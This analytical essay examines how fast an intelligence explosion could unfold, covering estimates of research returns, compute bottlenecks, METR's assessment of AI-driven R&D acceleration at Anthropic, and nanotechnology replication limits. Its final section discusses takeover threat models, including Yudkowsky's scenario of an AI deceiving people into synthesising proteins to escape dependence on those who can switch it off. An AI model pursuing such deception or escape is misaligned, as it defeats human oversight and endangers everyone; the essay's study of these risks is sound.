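Ten rounds of self-improvement would fit in a week only if they averaged less than 17 hours each. According to Chan and colleagues, the largest training runs can last three months or more, and ten three-month runs in a row would take two and a half years. If the first round took three months and each later round took half as long as the one before, the eighth would take about 17 hours, but the first seven would have taken almost six months.

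Besides improving an existing model without retraining it, developers can use more efficient methods to reach a given level of ability with a shorter training run. But any efficiency gain used to shorten the run can't also be used to improve the model. If training becomes four times as efficient, a company can cut a three-month run to about three weeks and get an equally good model, or train for the full three months and get a better one. Cutting a three-month run to 17 hours would take a gain of about 130 times, and the resulting model would be no better.

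A company could also start a new run every week and let the runs overlap. Each run would get fewer chips and could not use results that the others had not yet produced.

Ord doubts that the quickest improvements are enough to cause an intelligence explosion. An AI can revise the software around itself in seconds, but developing better training methods takes months, and building a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. If an AI keeps redesigning its own tools while its underlying model stays the same, it will probably soon run out of worthwhile changes. Ord finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while the time between generations fell, continue at a fast but steady percentage rate once that time could fall no further, and finally level off.

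Rapid progress could be dangerous even if it followed none of these special curves. If AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress, and Ord thinks this alone would create many of the dangers people associate with an intelligence explosion.

### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill estimated r by comparing the growth of research effort with the growth of software efficiency. If efficiency doubles twice while effort doubles once, r is 2. They measured effort by the number of published papers in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful actions. Their central estimates ran from about 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. The uncertainty was very large, and one 90 per cent interval ran from 0.38 to 2.7. Only the interval for language models, about 1.07 to 3.2, lay entirely above 1.

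Paper counts are a poor measure of effort. Modern language models use a technique inspired by work in computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the effort behind their design. Ho and Whitfill also had no year-by-year record of software efficiency, so they had to assume it grew at a constant rate.

They then tried a different measure, OpenAI's staff and spending on computing power after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. They put annual growth at about 0.85 for staff, 1.3 for computing power and 1.1 for software efficiency, in units where one doubling is 0.69. They gave computing power two thirds of the weight in research effort. If staff get the remaining third, r is:

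1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This is just below the threshold, so the choice between two reasonable measures of effort can decide whether the model gives an explosion.

Chan and colleagues based their estimate of a tenfold speed-up on the average results from the three fields, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of A takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the pace becomes ten times faster after eight and a half doublings, or about 17 months.

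A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas most versions of the equation keep λ at or below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. The first row of the table below shows Chan and colleagues' case, and the other rows use the same first doubling of 4.5 months with lower values of λ.

| r | λ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
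|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 1.40 | 76% | 17 months |
| 1.39 | 1 | 82% | 23 months |
| 1.39 | 0.5 | 91% | 44 months |
| 1.2 | 1 | 89% | 37 months |
| 1.9 | 1 | 72% | 14 months |

Progress accelerates dramatically in all of these cases, but over one to four years. None of them includes a jump in speed at the moment of full automation. Such a jump would shorten the time in every row, and the forecasts of a takeoff in months or a few years include one.

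Chan and colleagues say the true r could be higher than estimated, because most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better use of tools, and because one brilliant researcher may achieve things that no number of mediocre ones could. They also say r could be lower during an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. The data come from years when computing power was growing very quickly, and some of the progress attributed to better ideas may have depended on that growth.

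### Whether researchers can replace chips

The 17-month calculation treats research effort as labour alone. AI researchers also need chips for their experiments, and in a software-driven explosion the stock of chips barely grows. If computing power has two thirds of the weight in research effort, doubling only the workforce raises effort by just 26 per cent (2 to the power of one third is about 1.26). Ho and Whitfill calculated that this would cut their estimates of r to a third of their original values. Even an estimate of 1.9 would fall to about 0.63, and progress would slow after full automation.

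That result assumes that companies can partly, but not easily, replace computing power with labour. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, a company can keep making progress on the same chips by adding researchers. If σ is below 1, the fixed stock of chips eventually limits research effort, however many researchers the company adds. An explosion would then be possible only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. But in that case, a constant number of human researchers could also have caused one, which seems unlikely.

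In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They collected headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and computing power for 27 combinations of company and year between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If companies responded by using far more computing power per employee, this suggests that computing power and employees can replace each other.

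On this simple measure σ was 2.58, well above 1. Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which the scarce input is the number of experiments nearly as large as the newest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing power, as one would expect if researchers need large experiments to do their work. This time σ was −0.10, which is impossible in economic theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

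The difference between the two results comes from whether small experiments are good enough. Suppose a company reserves as much computing power for experiments as it uses to train its next model. It can test one idea at full size, or a thousand ideas on models that need a thousandth of the computing power. A million AI researchers could make good use of the small tests if the findings reliably carried over to large models. If only full-size tests counted, nearly all of the researchers would be waiting to run one.

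Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AIs might get better at designing informative small tests. But a method can work well in a small model and fail in a large one, and nobody has shown how often this happens with the improvements that matter most.

The data are too weak to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing power each company used for research, so they took one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This effectively assumes that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also uncertain. When they calculated the price of computing power differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing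 the threshold.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that both of them worked on, calls these findings inconclusive. It also cites an estimate that final training runs used only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and that the rest went to experiments and other training that didn't lead directly to a product. The ratio of the second to the first is about nine to one, whereas the earlier paper assumed one to three.

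A shortage of chips might limit an explosion but still allow a large acceleration. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a case where σ is just below 1, at about 0.83. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could then speed up software progress only about thirtyfold. Society would still have to cope with thirty years of ordinary software progress in one year, or about seven months of it each week.

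The software itself could also limit self-improvement. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of a system's computing power, and AIs are good at improving only one of them. Even if they made that process a thousand times as efficient, the whole system would be less than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect uneven abilities of this kind to cause growth spurts, in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls. Some improvements also have a low upper limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

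Better algorithms may need more chips to deliver their full benefit. Cunningham and colleagues cite research finding that the efficiency of the main stage of training rose about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models, but only about 1.5-fold for small ones. In an extreme case, new algorithms would be useless until companies had trained larger models, and an explosion on a fixed stock of chips would stop almost at once.

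Training data are another possible obstacle, because much of what looks like better software is better data. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Patel describes a study he paid for that compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in the main stage of training than better designs did. Patel doesn't think this would stop an explosion, because the gains came mostly from better filtering and better artificially generated text. Machine-learning researchers do this work, so AIs that replaced them could do it too.

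This is a good answer for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the results, but it is less convincing for biology or running a factory, where somebody may have to collect new data from the world. An explosion could therefore make AI much better at AI research some time before it became equally good at everything else.

Cunningham and colleagues also calculated how strong the feedback must be for acceleration to sustain itself without more people or chips. They assumed an r of 1 and used Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which a doubling of software efficiency is worth about 4.5 points. Those 4.5 points would have to roughly double research productivity, a gain of about 15 per cent per point. They roughly estimate that the gain since early 2025 has been about 9 per cent per point, based on a self-reported speed-up that they consider too high. By this calculation the loop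 was not yet self-sustaining, although each point has probably been adding more to research productivity as the models improve.

### Thorstad's argument from diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that an intelligence explosion depends on growth that its supporters, Chalmers and Bostrom in particular, haven't justified. *Summary*, an online digest of the paper, lists five reasons to doubt this growth, one of which is that good ideas become harder to find. One example is drug research, where a billion dollars (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty newly approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. If AI research is similar, each improvement will take more research than the last, and a smarter AI may still not find the next one any sooner.

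Thorstad's argument is strong against I. J. Good's original reasoning, which doesn't account for diminishing returns. In the research equation, progress slows whenever β is larger than λ.

But diminishing returns do not by themselves prevent an explosion. β is above zero whenever ideas get harder to find, and progress still accelerates if the workforce grows fast enough to make up for it. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. An 18-fold increase is a little over four doublings, and over the same period the number of transistors on a leading chip doubled about twenty times, which gives an r of nearly 5. If every doubling of transistors had also doubled the number of chip researchers, progress would have accelerated enormously.

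A human research workforce can't grow as fast as an automated one could. Chan and colleagues note that the US research workforce took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. They estimate that after full automation, efficiency gains at the current pace would expand the AI research workforce by the same factor within months or years. The history of drugs and chips shows that ideas get harder to find, but it can't show what happens when the number of researchers rises in step with the technology. The r calculated for chips from researchers alone is also too high, because spending on equipment grew along with the workforce.

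Thorstad's stronger argument is that very fast growth over a long period is an extraordinary claim and needs a lot of evidence. The estimates of r have wide error margins, most of which include values below 1, and the one attempt to measure whether researchers can replace chips gave opposite answers. Ord adds that no measurement over a limited range can prove that growth will continue to accelerate beyond that range.

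The same uncertainty makes it hard to rule out an explosion. A takeoff could also be dangerous with much less than the unlimited growth in the equations. Physical limits must eventually bring r below 1, but a thousandfold gain in software takes only ten doublings. Those doublings would take about 18 months if r stayed at the value Chan and colleagues estimated and chips and data didn't hold research back.

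## How much AI is speeding up AI research so far

Whether an intelligence explosion is near depends partly on how much AI already contributes to AI research. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR, an evaluation group, unusually wide access to internal data.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment team, equivalent to two and a half full-time researchers, had access to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied figures on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Chan and Huamani report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies let it use their models free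 of charge (*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and its link to messier work is uncertain.

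Most of the published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR found that scores on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

The result depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump when the first Mythos model appeared and an otherwise steady rate of progress. That reading is much harder to defend when the internal models are included.

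When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 is an overestimate, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent. It thought that other factors had probably contributed in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet on its own make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

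Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because the company thought publishing it could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could still publish its main conclusions, which it based on more than the index. But it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another group with the same access might have reached a different figure.

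Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

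The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has plausibly doubled the pace. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed their early-warning threshold.

### What the other companies report

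Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026). The company said AI wrote most of its production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. It also said its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, in an interview, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

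Both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company needs more and more research effort to keep up its old pace, and AI may be supplying the extra effort. Progress would then look steady even though it would have slowed without AI.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also reported large changes in its researchers' work, with staff writing code faster and running more experiments. But it warned that overall progress would probably not speed up as much.

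Anthropic has published the most dramatic numbers. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude now writes more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merges, and that its success rate on the hardest and least specified coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent. Anthropic also regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. Code already used for a company's largest training runs probably has much less room for improvement.

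Some of the difference between the companies is probably real. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay written before METR's assessment, guesses that Google DeepMind gets a much smaller speed-up because its models are worse at coding and at working as agents. But each company also uses its own index and chooses its own baseline, and outsiders have examined only Anthropic's data in this way. Commercial motives could also affect what a company publishes. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic's figures were unaudited and came days after the company filed to go public.

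### Why faster coding has a smaller effect on progress

A programmer who works twice as fast does not double the pace of AI progress. Suppose that researchers spend 40 per cent of their time coding, and AI doubles the speed of that part:

1. A hundred hours of work now takes 80 hours, so researchers are 1.25 times as productive.
2. Research also needs computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, software progress speeds up by the square root of 1.25, or about 1.12 times.
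3. If better software accounts for 70 per cent of AI progress, and larger training runs and more data for the rest, the overall pace rises by 70 per cent of 0.12, or about 8 per cent.

*My picture of the present in AI* estimates an overall speed-up of 1.15 to 1.2 times when engineers work 1.6 times as fast.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, runs this calculation backwards from METR's result. If AI doubles the overall pace through software alone, software progress must be more than twice as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times. If labour and experiments matter equally, the effective labour required is the square of that range, or four to nine times as much. Because researchers have been using up the easier ideas more quickly for several months, Cotra thinks the speed-up needed by now may be about tenfold.

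Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This differs from turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. The estimate fits informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put their speed-up from internal models at about 12 times.

Other evidence from 2026 suggests smaller gains. In a METR (2026) survey published in May, people reported that AI tools made them three times as fast but the value of their work had risen only 1.4 to 2 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls a fourfold speed-up of all technical work very unlikely. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that Anthropic's eightfold increase in code implied a more than twofold speed-up from coding agents, if each line was as good as before. Colleagues at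 METR disagreed with some of Kwa's assumptions.

These estimates are mostly for weaker models, and the gains may have grown quickly since. Cotra's tenfold figure is also sensitive to the weight given to labour. Before accounting for ideas getting harder to find, making software progress 2.5 times as fast requires speeding up researchers about 6.3 times if labour has a weight of one half, and about 4 times if it has a weight of two thirds.

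### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

AI could double the pace of research without setting off an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that the acceleration would become self-sustaining if research productivity rose by 15 per cent per index point. So far it has risen by roughly 9 per cent per point.

METR's result can be compared with this threshold. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a commentary on the forum LessWrong, puts the current trend on METR's graph at about 29 points a year. Suppose that AI gave Anthropic's researchers no help in October 2025 and made them ten times as productive a year later. If Anthropic's points are about the same size as Epoch AI's, productivity rose by roughly 8 per cent per point. At 15 per cent per point, the researchers would have become almost 60 times as productive over the same year.

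So the doubled pace does not show that the loop already sustains itself, even on generous assumptions about how much AI helps. But the loop could be closer to sustaining itself than this comparison implies. The gain of 8 per cent per point is an average over the year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain has been increasing. They also set r, the returns to research effort, at 1. If r is 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, a gain of about 8 per cent per point would be enough to sustain the loop.

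### Forecasts based on the new pace

Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. This depends on how much more progress it takes to double the pace again. If it takes two years' worth at the old pace, Anthropic would reach the next doubling in a year, since it now moves twice as fast. If it takes six months' worth, Anthropic would need three months.

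The AI Futures Project also revised its forecasts in response to METR's assessment. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone has sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate, which puts Anthropic five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 per cent under even the group's most aggressive model. The group then used several methods to forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher, its milestone for automated research.

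| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth of self-reported labour speed-ups | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

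The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods rely heavily on METR's estimate and on Anthropic's own data. If AI accounts for much less of the acceleration than METR guessed, several of the dates would shift together. The February date deserves the least confidence because it comes from a small, unusual minority of the runs of a model whose predictions had just been badly wrong. When the group also required those runs to show a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the forecasts became later.

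Lifland and colleagues nevertheless all expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming companies do not deliberately slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance somewhat below 50 per cent and thinks some people are overreacting to one report. Small changes in the rate of acceleration can shift the date a lot.

dprkay redrew METR's graph to see whether other explanations fit. A single jump when the first Mythos model appeared, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, matches the data quite well. Hiring may also have contributed, since two of the eleven researchers whom METR quoted named it as one of the biggest factors. The scores are noisy enough that a single straight line might still be correct. Even so, dprkay's best guess is that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has recently reached about twice. This differs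 from METR's account mainly in when the speed-up happened.

A new training method can also speed up progress once without making it keep accelerating. Epoch AI examined four public measures of AI ability and found that three had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Separate straight lines fitted these measures best, which suggests that progress was steady at each rate.

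Revenue can mislead in a similar way. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year throughout, and OpenAI's grew three- to fourfold. Combined growth sped up largely because Anthropic's share of the total rose.

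These doubts are strong reasons not to treat a takeoff in 2027 as settled, but weaker reasons to dismiss the doubling itself, since METR had seen much more evidence than its critics. Informed people still differ widely. Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, and Erdil gives a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029.

### What the measurements imply about hours or weeks

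If each doubling of software efficiency adds 4.5 index points, a rise of 29 points a year is equivalent to a doubling about every eight weeks, compared with every fifteen weeks at the earlier pace. The rise includes the effect of larger training runs, so software alone is doubling more slowly. In the research equation with p at 1.5, a one-week takeoff has to start with a doubling time of 2.4 days, about 23 times shorter than eight weeks.

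Each generation of models also still takes a long time. dprkay guesses that improvements to the main stage of training take three to six months to show up in a model's scores, and that changes to later training show up sooner. Researchers also need time to learn how to use a much better model. At present, a week is too short for one full cycle of improvement that includes a large new training run.

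The table shows how long a takeoff might last if it began at today's pace of progress, which is double the old pace. It covers two possible gaps between human-level AI and superintelligence, measured in years of progress at the old pace.

| Pace from now on | Three years of progress | Ten years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at twice the old pace | 18 months | 5 years |
| Doubles every year | 12 months | 26 months |
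| Doubles every six months | 10 months | 18 months |
| Doubles every three months | 7 months | 12 months |

To make three years of progress in a week, a company would have to work at about 156 times its old pace, or 78 times its current pace. If its pace doubled every three months, it would reach that speed in 19 months. By then the company would have made far more than ten years of progress.

These figures fit a takeoff of months or a few years much better than one of hours or weeks. They would not apply if somebody discovered a much more efficient learning algorithm, as Byrnes expects, or if human-level AI arrived only after research had become far faster. Measurements of today's language models cannot rule out either case.

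The first sign of a much faster takeoff should be a shorter time between one internal model and the next. If that time fell from months to days while each model was still a large improvement on the last, the main obstacle to a takeoff in weeks would be gone. Another sign would be millions of AI researchers making rapid progress on a fixed stock of chips, because that would mean small experiments were enough. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

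*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes further measures, including how researchers spend their time, what AI systems are allowed to do, and how often those systems subvert their instructions or controls. If people stopped choosing research directions and only approved results, the research loop could run at the speed of the AI. OpenAI's follow-up post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), already covers several such measures, including researchers' time, the number of experiments, and spending on agents relative to labour costs.

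Spending on AI can change within weeks. dprkay notes that the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers doubled their use of AI between 10 July and 15 August, to about $7,500 each per day. Their research output may have grown much less. Use also cannot keep growing this fast for long unless AI becomes cheaper to run.

METR's study took eleven weeks, longer than the takeoff that Yudkowsky described. To notice a takeoff that fast, a company would have to track its internal models every day, and governments would need access to the same figures while the models were still in training. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies report some of these measures confidentially, which would also let them share information that they now redact.

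## Whether self-replicating nanotechnology could turn intelligence into power within days

A superintelligence would start as software in somebody's data centre. It would need electricity, cooling and replacement chips, and the people who supply them could switch it off. Designs alone would not free it from those people, so Yudkowsky's timescale of weeks or hours depends on a fast way to turn designs into physical equipment. His usual answer is molecular nanotechnology, which would give the AI machines that need no human workers.

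### Drexler's molecular machines

The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea of self-replicating nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He proposed molecular machines called assemblers, which would hold reactive molecules and press them into place one after another. An assembler that could copy itself would produce more assemblers to do the work. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas (2000), examines the dangers. It starts from Drexler's warning that artificial bacteria "could spread like blowing pollen" and destroy the biosphere in days, which is known as the grey goo scenario.

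Drexler's book *Nanosystems* (1992) describes factories made of stiff, diamond-like parts. He calculated that one molecular arm of four million atoms could place about a million molecules a second, and that a complete factory could make its own mass in roughly 1,000 seconds. Freitas estimated that the simplest self-sufficient replicator would contain about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds, but nobody has built any of these machines.

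A molecular factory might still depend on outside supplies. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a project led by Freitas and Ralph Merkle, describes a desktop version that needs electricity, cooling and simple molecules such as natural gas. It could replace a lot of human labour, but an AI that relied on it would still need a power station until the factory had made enough solar panels.

Yudkowsky's best-known scenario, from 2022, goes further. An AI designs proteins and gets people to make them without knowing what they are for. The proteins form crude molecular machines, which then build tougher ones. A computational physicist writing as titotal (2023) investigated the scenario in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, which quotes Yudkowsky's description of machines that "replicate with solar power and atmospheric CHON", meaning carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from the air. Yudkowsky presents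 this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, so he doesn't claim that an AI would choose this exact design.

### Sixty doublings

A bacterium weighs about a picogram, which is a trillionth of a gram. A tonne is a million grams, so growing from a picogram to a tonne means multiplying by 10¹⁸. This takes about 60 doublings, since 2⁶⁰ is roughly 1.15 × 10¹⁸.

| Time to make one copy | Time from a picogram to a tonne |
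|---|---|
| 100 seconds (Freitas's smallest replicator) | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 seconds (Drexler's factory) | 17 hours |
| 20 minutes (a fast bacterium) | 20 hours |
| 1 day | 2 months |
| 1 week | 14 months |

These times start when the first working replicator exists, so they leave out the time needed to design and build it. They also assume that every machine keeps working, but Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, point out that real replicators would wear out or suffer damage. If every machine makes one copy per round and a fifth of all the machines then break, the total grows 1.6-fold per round and takes 88 rounds to reach a tonne. If half of them break, the total doesn't grow. A first design is likely to be unreliable, so breakage could matter more than copying speed.

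Replicators also need food. Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World* points out that bacteria are already tiny machines that take their surroundings apart and copy themselves. If one bacterium and its descendants kept doubling every 20 minutes, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. This never happens because they soon run out of food.

### Energy, raw materials and waste heat

Freitas took from *Nanosystems* a typical energy cost of about 100 megajoules for each kilogram of new machinery. A tonne would therefore take about 28,000 kilowatt-hours, less than three average American homes use in a year. But half of this energy goes into the last doubling. If that doubling takes 20 minutes, the machines need:

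500 kg × 100 MJ/kg ÷ 1,200 seconds ≈ 42 megawatts

At the 10 per cent efficiency Freitas assumed for solar-powered machines, this would take about a square kilometre of strong sunlight. A large AI data centre uses more power than that, so an AI might find the energy, but using that much would be hard to hide. If each doubling takes a day, the last one needs only about 0.6 megawatts.

The machines in Yudkowsky's scenario would live on air and sunlight, which slows them down. Freitas calculated that a machine two thousandths of a millimetre across would need 3 to 15 hours to collect enough solar energy for one copy. It would also need more than three hours to collect enough carbon, because air contains so little carbon dioxide. Sixty doublings at this speed would take one to five weeks. Smaller machines copy themselves faster, but they also need shielding from ultraviolet light. For the smallest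 shielded design that could keep reproducing, Freitas used a copying time of about 46 minutes.

Some raw materials are scarce too. Existing designs for diamond-like machines contain several per cent sulphur, while living things contain very little. Freitas estimated that gathering enough sulphur could make replication take up to 41 times as long. At worst, a copying time of 20 minutes would become almost 14 hours, and growing to a tonne would take about five weeks. A better designer could avoid much of this delay by using less sulphur.

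Waste heat sets the strictest limit on replicators that try to consume the whole biosphere. In one of Freitas's examples, machines that can copy themselves in 100 seconds multiply at full speed until they together weigh about 50 million tonnes. Any faster growth would then produce enough heat to raise the Earth's average surface temperature above 27 °C. Each later doubling therefore has to take twice as long as the one before, and the last 17 or so take about seven months in total. If the machines warmed the planet by only about 4 °C, they would need about 20 months to finish.

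This heat limit does little to prevent a takeover within days. It starts to matter only when the nanomachines weigh 50 million tonnes, as much as 500 large aircraft carriers. An AI could defeat humanity before then, since it doesn't need to consume the biosphere to do so.

Freitas may also have assumed machines that were too wasteful. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, endorsed the complaint that Freitas gave the defenders an immune system covering the whole planet, while the attackers couldn't match the efficiency of green plants. Drexler thought the machines could in theory need only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, a thousandth of the usual figure. The final doubling could then take about 1,000 seconds without making the planet hot enough to boil water. Freitas knew of no design close to this efficiency. The physics of energy and heat therefore allows growth within days, if somebody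 can build a suitable replicator.

### Whether anyone could build one

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in 2001 that Drexler's assemblers were impossible. The fingers of a molecular arm would be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit around a chemical reaction and control every atom in it. They would also be too sticky, because an atom might bond to a finger and not come off.

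Drexler and Smalley debated this in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Drexler said he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes, which build proteins in cells, do precise chemistry without them. *Grey goo is unlikely* quotes Smalley's reply that controlling a reaction would take "something very much like an enzyme". Enzymes work in water, and Smalley doubted that such chemistry could produce materials like steel or silicon crystals. Drexler answered that his factories would guide the molecules with machinery and would not need water.

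Drexler had the better argument about fingers, but no experiment showing that his alternative worked. In 2006 the US National Research Council reviewed the question for Congress and took neither side. It found that scientists could make theoretical calculations about such factories, but could not reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient real ones would be. It recommended funding experiments to test the theory.

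Living cells prove that molecular replicators are possible. Some cells copy themselves in 20 minutes, and algae need only sunlight, air, water and a few minerals to reproduce. But cells are soft and slow-moving, and they do their chemistry in water. They are much weaker evidence that a replicator could be as hard as diamond, or could eat almost anything and outcompete all living things.

titotal found that the Nanofactory Collaboration's publications were nearly all theoretical. Its only experimental team, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond surfaces and got a few blurred images. The team then switched to silicon, which is much easier to work with. In 2023 titotal concluded that placing even one pair of carbon atoms had proved too hard, and guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research,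 if they were possible at all. Enthusiasts had been badly wrong before. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that the technology would arrive by 2010.

Researchers have since done what titotal described as too hard, though on silicon. At CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) put pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points on a silicon surface (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*). They arranged nine pairs in an X and lengthened other pairs into chains of four atoms. Success rates ranged from 84 to 97 per cent, depending on the step. In a companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) report removing about ten silicon atoms in sequence. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote both papers.

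This is impressive progress, but it is very far from a replicator. Building one with 70 million atoms would take 35 million placements if the atoms were added in pairs. With a success rate of 93 per cent, the chance of even 100 successes in a row is about 1 in 1,400. The researchers can sometimes remove a misplaced atom, but they can't yet correct most errors. If each placement took an hour, the job would last 4,000 years, whereas Drexler's arm would make a million placements a second. The experiments were also done at extremely low temperatures, and chemists had to make the molecular tools by ordinary methods.

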